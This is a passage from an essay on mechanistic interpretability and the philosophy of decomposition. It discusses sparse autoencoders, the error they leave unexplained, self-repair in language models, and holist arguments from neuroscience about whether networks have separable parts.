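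Elhage and colleagues distinguish decomposability from alignment with neurons. A network's activations are decomposable if we can describe them by features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features, and these features may lie in any direction. A large network has room for many such features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may work like a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, but they warn that it is very unclear how much of the toy model carries over to real networks.

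A network in superposition may not represent a given feature at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same model with equally important features, describes an intermediate regime in which the network overlaps some features and drops others. If an investigator looks for a dropped feature, finding nothing is the correct result.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The experimenters chose the features in the toy model, but researchers studying a real network have only the activations and must work out both the features and their directions. Older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis don't help much, because they find at most as many directions as there are dimensions, while a sparse autoencoder can find many more.

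To build one, a researcher picks a layer of the model, runs the model on a large amount of text and records the layer's activations at every position. Each record is a list x of n numbers. She then trains a second network on these records. Its first half, the encoder, computes m new numbers from x, where m is much larger than n, often 32 times as large:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder then tries to rebuild x from a dictionary of m directions d₁, …, d_m, using the numbers in z as their strengths:

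x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is large when the reconstruction is poor. The sum is large when the autoencoder uses many items or uses them strongly, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much the sum counts. After training, most of the numbers in z are 0 for any input. The researcher then looks at the pieces of text for which an item is active and tries to say what they have in common.

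The pentagon shows why the penalty is needed. An activation of length 1 along d₁ is also 1.62d₂ + 1.62d₅, the sum of its two neighbours. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first. This is the right choice if features usually occur alone, which the method relies on. But if the second and fifth features occur together, each with strength 0.5, the autoencoder will instead report the first feature with strength 0.31.

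The penalty also makes the autoencoder assign too small a number to each item it correctly picks. If x is exactly a times one dictionary item of length 1, the total is lowest when that item's number in z is a − λ/2 instead of a. Newer designs largely avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in z, while JumpReLU autoencoders set any number below a learned threshold to zero.

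Researchers first applied the method to small transformers in 2023. One of these models had a single layer of 512 neurons. The neurons had mixed responses, but many of the dictionary items for that layer responded to one recognizable kind of text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mention DNA sequences and legal terminology among the subjects that dictionary items responded to. Later work extended the method to large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

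As with the matrix W, calling that layer integrated would have been correct only for its neurons, which had no distinct jobs, because directions in the layer did have them.

### How a dictionary can miss parts

Sparse autoencoders have their own limitations, which take up much of the discussion in Sharkey and colleagues' review.

One problem is *geometry*. A dictionary consists of single directions, so it represents circular features, such as the days of the week, poorly. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, and the autoencoder represents each point with a single dictionary item. With seven evenly spaced items, it can miss a point by up to 43 per cent of the circle's radius. With 70 items, it misses by at most 4.5 per cent, but the researcher now has 70 seemingly separate items where the network has one two-dimensional part. Sharkey and colleagues list how features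 are arranged relative to one another among the things that a dictionary leaves unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder does worse on activity that is spread evenly over many dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, if the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the share of such activity that a TopK code captures shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows and the number of active items stays fixed. For example, in Gaussian noise with 2,000 dimensions, the 50 largest coordinates hold on average only about 17 per cent of the squared length. A sparse dictionary would miss most of this kind of activity even if the network used it for a single, well-defined job.

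Even if the right dictionary exists, the search may not find it, just as Sutter and colleagues' training missed a perfect alignment map that their theorem guarantees. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, all equally frequent. A TopK autoencoder found 99.9 per cent of the features, while a closely related design, BatchTopK, found only three features.

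The result also depends on the *data* used to train the autoencoder. Many chat models refuse harmful requests, and Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good dictionary item for refusing, while those trained on conversations have one. A researcher with only the general dictionary could easily have concluded that refusal had no part of its own. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a study that replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with an autoencoder's reconstructions. This reduced the model's performance by 40 per cent if the autoencoder had been trained on general text, but by only 10 per cent if it had been trained on text for the task.

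A search can also fail because the researcher has misdescribed *the behaviour*. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A researcher who assumes that such a network recognizes fish by shape will look for parts that detect fins and tails. She may find none and conclude that the network recognizes fish in some integrated way, when it has a part that detects fingers. Similarly, a small transformer learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. It did this using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, so a search for parts that add digits and carry would have found nothing.

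Better tools for looking inside the network wouldn't correct this kind of mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the search for a mechanism typically begins by identifying and describing the behaviour to be explained. They recommend testing unusual cases and looking for patterns in how a model fails. Photographs of fish with nobody holding them would be an obvious test here.

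### What the dictionary leaves over

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a real model's activations exactly, and the model's predictions get worse when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when GPT-4 ran on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but take a lot of computing power to train. At the extreme, a dictionary would have one item for every activation in the data, which would explain no more than listing a function's values in a table.

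More often, researchers report the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction fails to explain. *Variance* is the activations' average squared distance from their mean. This share can differ greatly between layers of the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested publicly available autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, on the study's task prompts. The unexplained share was 6 per cent at the earliest layer and 53 per cent at layer 22, the worst. To keep the model's outputs unchanged, the study added the remainder back as a fixed term. This is common, but at layer 22 it leaves more than half of the variance unanalysed.

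A low share of unexplained variance can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders that explain 99.96 per cent of the variance in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. Nearly all of this variance lies along one direction, so an autoencoder that reproduced only that direction would explain about 99.9 per cent. Outside it, the autoencoders left 33 per cent of the variance unexplained, about 890 times the reported unexplained share. Across the models tested, the unexplained share outside the main direction ranged from 12 to 33 per cent.

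Researchers often call what a decomposition leaves unexplained "dark matter". The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the name covers several quantities that aren't interchangeable. For instance, a loss of predictive performance and a share of unexplained variance measure different things.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the remainder consists of. They computed the error x − x̂ for about 247,000 activations from each of three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They then fitted a linear map to predict the error from x and tested it on held-out activations.

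This test is used because a feature missing from the dictionary should leave a predictable error. Whenever the feature occurs, the error contains its direction, multiplied by its strength. If the feature overlaps little with others, a weighted sum of the numbers in x gives this strength. Errors due to missing features should therefore be mostly linear in x.

Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error in this way, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across autoencoders. The size of the error was easier to predict, and a weighted sum of the activations usually accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same pieces of text as small ones.

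By contrast, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict remained a roughly constant share of the total variance in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, even over several orders of magnitude, when the number of active items was fixed. In some other layers it fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error separately. These left 54 per cent of the linear part and 59 per cent of the non-linear part unexplained, and the items from the non-linear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that the non-linear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

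The later layers are also sensitive to the non-linear part. When Engels and colleagues added it back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved about as much as one would expect from that part's size.

### What each reading makes of the remainder

A defender of the ontological reading can point to this component, which affects the model's predictions and, in the middle layers, doesn't shrink as dictionaries grow. If some of a network's computation had no separable parts, a search for parts might well leave something like this behind.

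If the limit lies in the method, the same facts have several possible explanations. The remainder may contain circles or other shapes that single directions describe poorly, or features that spread over several layers. Engels and colleagues found some support for features spread over layers, since they could predict between 4 and 14 per cent of the non-linear error using autoencoders for the model components that feed into the layer. The encoder may also select the wrong items even when the dictionary contains the right ones. To test this, they replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for a better combination. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the non-linear part hardly changed, so a poor encoder probably explains little of that part.

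None of these explanations is well established. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that neither curved shapes nor structure across layers would by itself cause an error that no dictionary could remove. A larger dictionary can keep improving its approximation of a curved shape, as in the example of the circle. The review also describes a proposal that activations consist of a sparse sum of features plus a dense component spread over many dimensions. This would explain an error that no dictionary could remove, but nobody has identified such a component in a trained model.

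Changing the method has sometimes substantially reduced the error that a decomposition leaves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that letting the dominant direction bypass the autoencoder removed 33.9 per cent of the remaining error in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models. About a third of the remaining error in Qwen-2.5-7B was therefore due to the method, but this result provides little evidence about what caused the rest.

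Even a remainder that no sparse dictionary could remove would be weak evidence for the ontological reading. It would show that the activations aren't entirely a sparse sum of directions, but the ontological reading rules out every admissible kind of part, and a circle or a dense component could also have a distinct job. Reconstruction error also measures only how well a set of parts reproduces the activations (the tolerance ε), not how strongly those parts interact (the bound β). Whether a dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly or poorly, its items might depend heavily on one another in the next layer or hardly interact.

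Sharkey and colleagues also object that autoencoders decompose the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, while the mechanism is in the weights. Some newer methods, such as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), decompose the weights directly, but superposition causes problems there too. In the pentagon, multiplying Wᵀ by W gives a connection of strength 0.31 between neighbouring features, which exists only because they share dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one example. A researcher who counts them as real interactions will overestimate how integrated the network is.

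### Interpretable parts in a random network

The tools can miss parts of a network, but they can also appear to find parts in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the models before any training.

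The dictionary items were scored using another language model. It read examples of text on which an item was active and wrote an explanation of the item. It then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new examples had really activated the item. An item scored well if these judgements were accurate.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and reconstruction quality was often similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, so the model's input no longer indicated when two occurrences were the same word. The scores then fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

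One possible explanation is that the text itself has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. If the input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random layers with ReLU can make activations look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

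If this is right, the autoencoder may describe the random network accurately. The network passes on information about which words are present, and the dictionary lists that information. But the dictionary's items describe the text, since the random network has learned no computation for them to explain. Interpretable items in a trained network therefore don't refute the ontological reading unless we have reason to think they reflect something the network learned.

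Heap and colleagues did find such a difference when they measured how many distinct words activated an item. In the random networks, items tended to respond to only one or a few words in every layer. In the trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. They therefore criticize the average scores and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. They also cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

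Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version, they started with random dictionary directions and required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, this version nearly matched a normal autoencoder in explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). It did about as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

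But a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, so these dictionaries were far from random. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Scores barely changed on only one test, which measures how well the single best dictionary item identifies a property of a text, such as whether a review is positive. In one comparison, the normal and the random dictionary both scored 0.70. Each had 73,728 items, so some were likely to match the property by chance.

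## Does strong interaction show that there are no separable parts?

The evidence so far has come from attempts to find parts. Some philosophers argue that such attempts are unnecessary for certain systems, because how the elements interact already shows that there are no separable parts. If they are right, an investigator could reach the ontological reading from observed features of a network, and the shortcomings of her tools wouldn't matter.

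### The holist inference

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls this kind of argument a *holist inference*. It runs as follows:

1. A mechanistic explanation requires decomposition and localization.
2. In complex systems, a part's function can change with events outside the part. It also depends on continual, time-sensitive interactions with other parts, and on the topology of the network, which is the pattern of connections in the whole.
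3. A part of this kind has no function of its own.
4. The system therefore can't be decomposed.
5. Mechanistic explanation therefore fails, and another kind of model has to do the explaining, such as equations for the dynamics of the whole system.

An influential version is Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero's 2013 paper *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, which argues that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both localization and decomposition. If so, mechanists must either stretch their account to include these explanations or accept them as counterexamples. A sequel adds that the dependence on context and global constraints is not an artefact of network models. The claim, like the ontological reading, is therefore about the systems themselves.

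Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, calls a system *non-decomposable* if the behaviour of any component, even over a short time, depends on the behaviour of many other individual components. A component can be a single element or any group of elements smaller than the whole system, so no such group is nearly independent of the rest.

His main example is an epidemic. In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz modelled a population as a ring in which each person has contact with a fixed number of nearest neighbours. They then moved each contact, with a small probability, to a randomly chosen person. In a ring of 1,000 people with ten contacts each, the shortest chain of contacts between two people averages about 50 links, compared with about three if all the contacts are random. Watts and Strogatz found that a very small share of random contacts greatly shortens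 the chains, even though most people's contacts still know one another. A disease that would otherwise have stayed local can then cause a large epidemic.

Rathkopf considers several ways of dividing this population and rejects them all. Individual people are distinct, but decomposition is meant to avoid representing every element. The groups of susceptible, infected and recovered people are not independent, because anyone who leaves one group immediately enters another. Local clusters of contacts fail because whether a cluster catches the disease depends on its links to the outside. Rathkopf explains the speed of the epidemic by a *pattern variable*, the share of long-range contacts. We can't work out its value from the number of people, the number of contacts each person has and what happens at each contact.

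A pattern variable can also explain what happens in one place. A road's *betweenness* is the share of pairs of intersections whose shortest connecting route uses that road, so calculating it for one road requires a map of the whole city. Rathkopf cites a study of San Francisco and Boston in which betweenness and local travel demand together predicted traffic better than demand alone. He draws "a hard line" here, arguing that mechanistic explanation can't explain highly non-decomposable systems because it needs substructures that contribute to the whole in a fairly consistent way.

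These examples support the claim that a system can lack useful groups of elements smaller than the whole. But each road still carries traffic, and each person passes on infections in the same way as everyone else. Rathkopf himself thinks that network models work best when nobody disputes what the nodes are.

His definition also counts ordinary input as dependence. A calculator's adding circuit depends at every moment on the digits that other circuits send it, but its job is still to add them, whatever they are. To rule out parts with distinct jobs, a holist has to show that the jobs are unstable. Silberstein and Chemero's argument about the brain is closer to this, because it appeals to interactions that depend on timing and context.

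### Atomism and contextualism

Burnston agrees that the functions of parts often change with context, but denies that decomposition fails as a result. He argues that holists assume a particular view of decomposition, *atomism*, which combines two conditions:

- **Intrinsicality (INT):** we can specify a part's function "with limited reference to the system in which P functions", where P is the part.
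- **Priority (PRI):** we explain the functional properties of the system by the intrinsic functions of its parts.

The word "limited" allows for normal background conditions. A muscle fibre can move a hand only if there is a hand and the fibre receives the right signals. For an atomist, changes in these conditions may prevent the fibre from doing its job, but they can't change what that job is.

Together, the conditions imply that each part has a single function. A part's own construction might allow it to do several things, but we could not say when it does each one without referring to the rest of the system. Burnston therefore accepts that context-dependent functions refute atomism.

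He proposes a weaker view, *contextualism*, on which the brain is decomposable if we can say what function each part performs within a given context, and if the parts differ in how their functions vary from one context to another.

Area MT of the visual cortex illustrates both. Neuroscientists long described it as an area for motion, but later experiments found that 94 per cent of its cells respond selectively to both motion and depth. Electrical stimulation of the area can change an animal's judgements of depth. Since nearly all the cells respond to both, the atomist can't fix the description by splitting MT into a motion area and a depth area. A description broad enough to cover both functions, such as "processing visual information", would fit many other areas. But MT still differs from area V4, which represents a different range of features in different contexts.

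MT cells resemble the polysemantic neurons of language models. An interpretability researcher who expects each neuron to have one function makes the atomist's assumption. She can drop it by using a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in activation space instead of neurons, or by keeping the neurons and specifying the contexts in which each has a given function.

### How one group of cells can have two jobs

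To show that the holist inference is invalid, Burnston needs only one system that has all three of the holists' properties and that researchers can still decompose. His example is *multiplexing* in the brain, in which the same cells make different contributions depending on a background signal. He doesn't claim that every system is decomposable.

The background signal is the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of a patch of tissue, which rises and falls in waves. Suppose a group of cells fires equally often for light and for dark, but at the trough of the wave for light and at the peak for dark. The timing then distinguishes light from dark, though the firing rate alone can't. Other parts of the brain can respond selectively to one timing or the other, much as a radio receiver picks out one station by its carrier frequency.

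Burnston describes an experiment in which Canolty and colleagues recorded cells in the motor cortex of monkeys. The monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling the activity at an electrode implanted over the same cells. The cells' firing was related to the local beta rhythm (12 to 30 cycles per second) in a way that was consistent within each task but differed between the two. Burnston concludes that the same cells help to move the arm in one context and the cursor in the other.

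This experiment concerns changes within one area. For interactions between areas, Burnston turns to a study in which people judged the direction of moving dots and, after a delay, pressed a button. During the delay, beta rhythms in frontal and parietal areas became more synchronized. The strength of this synchrony predicted whether a person would answer correctly, but not which direction she would choose. The researchers proposed that these areas maintain the evidence during the delay, while other areas perceive the motion and prepare the movement.

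For network dependence, Rathkopf uses two memory studies in which people drove around a virtual neighbourhood and then recalled either how close the shops were to each other or the order in which they had visited them. Brain areas synchronized at 1 to 4 cycles per second for the spatial questions and at 7 to 10 for the temporal ones. The researchers also computed each area's betweenness and number of connections, which are pattern variables of the kind Rathkopf describes. The medial temporal lobe scored highest in both tasks, while prefrontal areas scored higher for temporal questions and parietal areas for spatial ones. The researchers proposed that the medial temporal lobe's function is to coordinate a slow rhythm across the network. They used pattern variables to find a division of labour, although Rathkopf's argument implies that looking for one would be unfruitful.

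The evidence for these assignments is limited. Burnston acknowledges that the studies he cites are generally correlational. Other experimenters have intervened on brain rhythms, for instance by disrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in rats, which impaired memory encoding. Such interventions show that synchrony matters, but not that each area does what the researchers propose. Still, Burnston's objection to the inference holds even if some of the assignments are wrong, as long as interaction and dependence on context are compatible with correct ones.

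### The cost of a new decomposition for every context

Holists can answer that contextualism saves decomposition by making it trivial. The sequel argues that if mechanists require localization and decomposition, their account is false of many biological systems, but if they drop the requirement, little distinguishes a mechanistic explanation from any other causal or dynamical one.

Contextualism could run into this problem if the parts' functions change with every context. If a system has 20 parts with one function each, 20 assignments describe it. If it has 1,000 contexts and each needs its own assignments, the description has 20,000 entries and still can't be used to predict what the parts do in context 1,001. Such a description would technically be a decomposition, but it would explain little more than a table of a random function's values does.

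Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, answers this objection by arguing that we can often find the mechanism that detects a context and reorganizes the system to suit it. He illustrates this with Plinko, a television game in which a ball drops through a board of obstacles. Suppose a lever behind the board rearranges the obstacles into corridors and clearings. The ball's possible paths now depend on the topology of the new layout, but the lever and its gears explain the change, and collisions with obstacles explain each path. If the 20 parts have two arrangements and a known switch between them, 40 assignments and one rule for the switch are enough.

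Burnston also gives examples from animals. In one experiment, mice had to compare two stimuli separated by a delay, then lick to the left if they matched and to the right if they didn't. The first stimulus thus set the context for responding to the second. The mice performed worse when researchers temporarily disabled a motor area called ALM during either the first stimulus or the delay. Disabling the orbitofrontal cortex impaired performance only if they did it during the first stimulus. Simple associations between a stimulus and a response survived without ALM. The results suggest that ALM helps compare the stimuli and does not merely carry out a decision made elsewhere.

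Contextualism is therefore most informative when there are few contexts, or when a short rule determines which functions apply. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston accepts that a system might meet neither condition. If the mechanism in one context depends on what set up that context, which depends on what came before, we may not be able to separate the mechanism from the rest of the system at any point. He treats this as an empirical possibility that researchers must examine case by case. The ontological reading could still be true of such a system, but establishing it would require evidence that the contexts can't be grouped, not just that they exist.

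A ReLU network splits into independent directions as long as the same neurons stay active. Each set of active neurons is a context, and the weights determine exactly when the network moves from one context to another, so we know both the decomposition within each context and the switching rule. But 1,000 neurons allow about 10³⁰¹ contexts, and a separate account of each would be useless. A contextual decomposition of the network is informative only if large groups of contexts share the same decomposition.

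### Whether parts keep their causal laws

In *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis on biochemical pathways, White (2016) argues that strength of interaction is the wrong thing to measure. Biochemists often isolate the parts of a pathway, study them separately and use the results to explain the whole. Bechtel and Richardson think this strategy assumes near-decomposability, which many pathways lack. White replies that they overstate the consequences of feedback and nonlinearity. In his view, the strategy assumes *causal law modularity*, meaning that the causal laws governing each part stay the same when the part is inside the whole.

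A small example shows the difference. Suppose part A produces an amount a = 10/(1 + b), where b is the output of part B, and B produces b = 2a. The two parts form a feedback loop, and A's law is nonlinear. Without B, b is 0 and A produces 10. With B attached, the loop settles at a = 2 and b = 4. B reduces A's output by 80 per cent, so the interaction is strong. Yet someone who had measured how each part responds in isolation could have predicted these numbers exactly.

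Now suppose that attaching B changes A's law to a = 21/(1 + b). The loop settles at a = 3 and b = 6, so the prediction from the isolated parts is wrong. The interaction is about as strong as before, but causal law modularity fails because A follows a law in the loop that it didn't follow alone.

White argues that the laws of pathways are highly sensitive to context, so decomposition may often be unwarranted. He also holds that emergence in a pathway requires a law of this new kind, but leaves open whether pathways meet that condition. A contextualist could accommodate the second loop by stating two laws for A and saying when each applies, but she would have to study A inside the loop to discover the second law.

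In a trained neural network, the smallest parts meet White's condition automatically. A neuron applies the same weights and the same ReLU whichever other neurons an experimenter switches off. The condition becomes informative for larger parts, or for higher-level descriptions such as "this head supplies the name". Experiments have to establish whether these parts behave the same way, and whether these descriptions remain true, when the network is disturbed. The most relevant experiments are those in which the network seems to reorganize itself.

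### When later layers compensate

When a researcher removes a component that contributes to an answer, the answer often gets worse by less than the component contributed, because other components partly compensate. Interpretability researchers call this *self-repair*.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters that was recalling facts. Knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, which typically restored about 70 per cent of the output. This was surprising because nobody had trained the model to cope with missing layers. Its developers had not used dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and causes some models to learn backups.

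*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words and word fragments) of text and found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads. The compensation was imperfect and appeared even for some heads in the last layer, which have no later layer to compensate for them.

Normalization, in which the model rescales its activations to a standard size, can make components interact even when none acts as a backup for another. Suppose that a head contributes 3 towards the right answer, other components contribute another 3, and the activations also contain 8 in an unrelated, perpendicular direction. Their total length is 10, so after rescaling to length 1 the answer gets 0.6. If a researcher removes the head, the length falls to about 8.5 and the answer gets 0.35 instead of the expected 0.3. The loss is about a sixth smaller than expected,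 although none of the remaining components has changed what it does.

Some AI safety researchers see self-repair as a sign of a more general limit on causal-mechanistic explanation, in which researchers identify a model's parts by intervening on them. If a network can produce the same behaviour by another route when one is missing, an intervention may not reveal which component is responsible. These researchers compare this to multiple realizability, the idea in philosophy of mind that different physical states can realize the same mental state. They conclude that such behaviour doesn't belong to specific layers and that better tools may not solve the problem.

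The premise about interventions is right. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. In the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help to supply the name "Mary". The logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", where logits are the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, or 11 per cent. An experimenter who ran only this test might conclude that the heads hardly matter, or that the whole network supplies the name.

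But earlier researchers had identified eight other heads that act as backups. Removing these together with the three primary heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a primary head writes p = 1 towards the right answer and a backup writes b = 1 − p, for a total of 1. Removing either head alone leaves the total at 1, because the backup writes 0 when the primary works and 1 when it is missing. Removing both reduces the total to 0.

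Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head, first with the primary heads present and then with them absent, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, a documented backup ranked above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Some other heads also ranked highly, and only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups.

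Gong and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps test whether any route can replace any other. They removed other sets of three heads, matched to the primary heads in the damage they caused, the change they made to the output and their depth in the network. The same ranking identified the backups no better than chance. The backups thus respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. When they removed the primary heads but held the recovered heads at their original outputs, performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that the recovered heads had been compensating.

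These findings count against inferring from self-repair that a network has no separable parts. They describe a network with redundant parts and a relation between them that can be stated. Similarly, an aircraft with a backup pump keeps its hydraulic pressure when one pump fails, even though the pumps are separate parts.

### A fixed response that looks like repair

The term "backup" still suggests that a component takes on a new function when another fails. If components did this, the decomposition would have to change with every ablation, and causal law modularity would fail for the larger parts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair involves no such change.

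Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. The models had to answer "true" or "false". In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's signal gradually instead of removing it. Suppose that a core neuron has activation 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. They assign a *dose* λ = 1 to the neuron's normal value, 0 to the midpoint and −1 to its value for the other statement. While the model reads the true statement, activations of 6, 5, 4 and 2 therefore correspond to doses of 1, ½, 0 and −1. Researchers often "remove" a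 neuron by setting its activation to 0, but here that gives a dose of −2, which pushes the signal well past its value for the false statement. A single ablation therefore tests only one dose, which the experimenter hasn't chosen.

At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or direction r supported the right answer. Between −1 and 1, this contribution was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

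Here own_r is r's contribution when the core carries no information, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to the core. If γ_r is negative, r is a *counterweight* to the core. For example, suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. In the undisturbed model, r contributes −2, so it works against the right answer. At dose 0 it contributes 1, and at dose −1 it contributes 4. An experimenter who compared only the intact model with one ablated version would see r change from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might think that r had changed to compensate for the ablation, when it follows the same rule at every dose.

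If a component switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would instead stay flat as the core's signal weakened, then rise after some threshold. To distinguish the two, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses 1, 0 and −1, then predicted those at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

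Fixed neuron weights don't guarantee a straight line here, because a later direction can affect the answer through many intermediate neurons. So the result is evidence that a strong interaction between larger parts can have a short description. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the weights connecting a direction to the core partly predicted the size of that direction's slope. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in the cases they checked.

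The evidence comes mostly from one true-or-false task, and from directions selected because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The fit to the intermediate doses shows that the response is smooth but doesn't prove that it is exactly linear, and the response levels off at doses well beyond −1. In the name task on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all seven as counterweights. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, and the new results don't yet cover enough cases to overturn that conclusion in general.

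The toy backup is dormant in the intact model, where it writes nothing, but it follows the same rule, b = 1 − p, before and after the ablation. So Gong and colleagues can be right that some heads become important only when others fail, even if those heads always respond to the same inputs in the same way.

The bound β determines whether the core and its counterweights count as separable parts. Disturbing the core substantially changes what the counterweights contribute, so they are not even approximately independent, but we can still state what each does and how it responds to the others. Strong interaction can therefore rule out a decomposition that requires independence without ruling out a weaker one.

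### Integration as the job of one part

A system can also be integrated because one of its parts does the integrating. In *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed for the human mind, many specialized processes work separately and compete for access to a shared workspace with limited capacity. The workspace then makes the winning content available to all the other processes. Every process depends on the whole system, as the holists require, but selecting and broadcasting content is a distinct job.

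An experimenter who located such a workspace in a language model would therefore have localized a function. She could test a candidate by blocking it, which should impair tasks that combine several kinds of information but spare tasks that need only one specialized process. The shared list of activations that each transformer layer reads and adds to would not be enough by itself, because a workspace has to select what to broadcast as well as make information widely available. If the experiment succeeded, the model would be integrated in Bechtel's sense, in which a system's parts have jobs that can be stated, and the ontological reading would be false of it.

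## How strongly does a failed search count against the existence of parts?

Strong interaction alone doesn't show that a network has no separable parts, so researchers who call a network integrated usually rely on failed searches for such parts. A failed search is like a negative medical test, whose strength as evidence depends on how often the test misses a disease that is present and how often it reports one that is absent.

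### What one failure is worth

Suppose a researcher is looking for parts of a certain kind, such as directions in activation space, and thinks that her network has them with probability p. Her method has a *detection rate* s, the probability that it finds such parts if they exist. It also has a *false-alarm rate* f, the probability that it reports such parts when there are none. If the method finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the parts exist anyway:

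p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Here p(1 − s) is the probability that the parts exist and the method misses them, and (1 − p)(1 − f) is the probability that there are no parts and the method finds none. If p is 0.7, f is 0.1 and s is 0.6, these two probabilities are 0.28 and 0.27, so the failure lowers the probability of parts from 0.7 to 0.28/0.55, or about 0.51. If s is 0.95 instead, the first probability is 0.035, and the failure lowers the probability of parts to about 0.11. The table also shows the effect of three failures, assuming the searches are independent.

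| Detection rate s | After one failure | After three independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |

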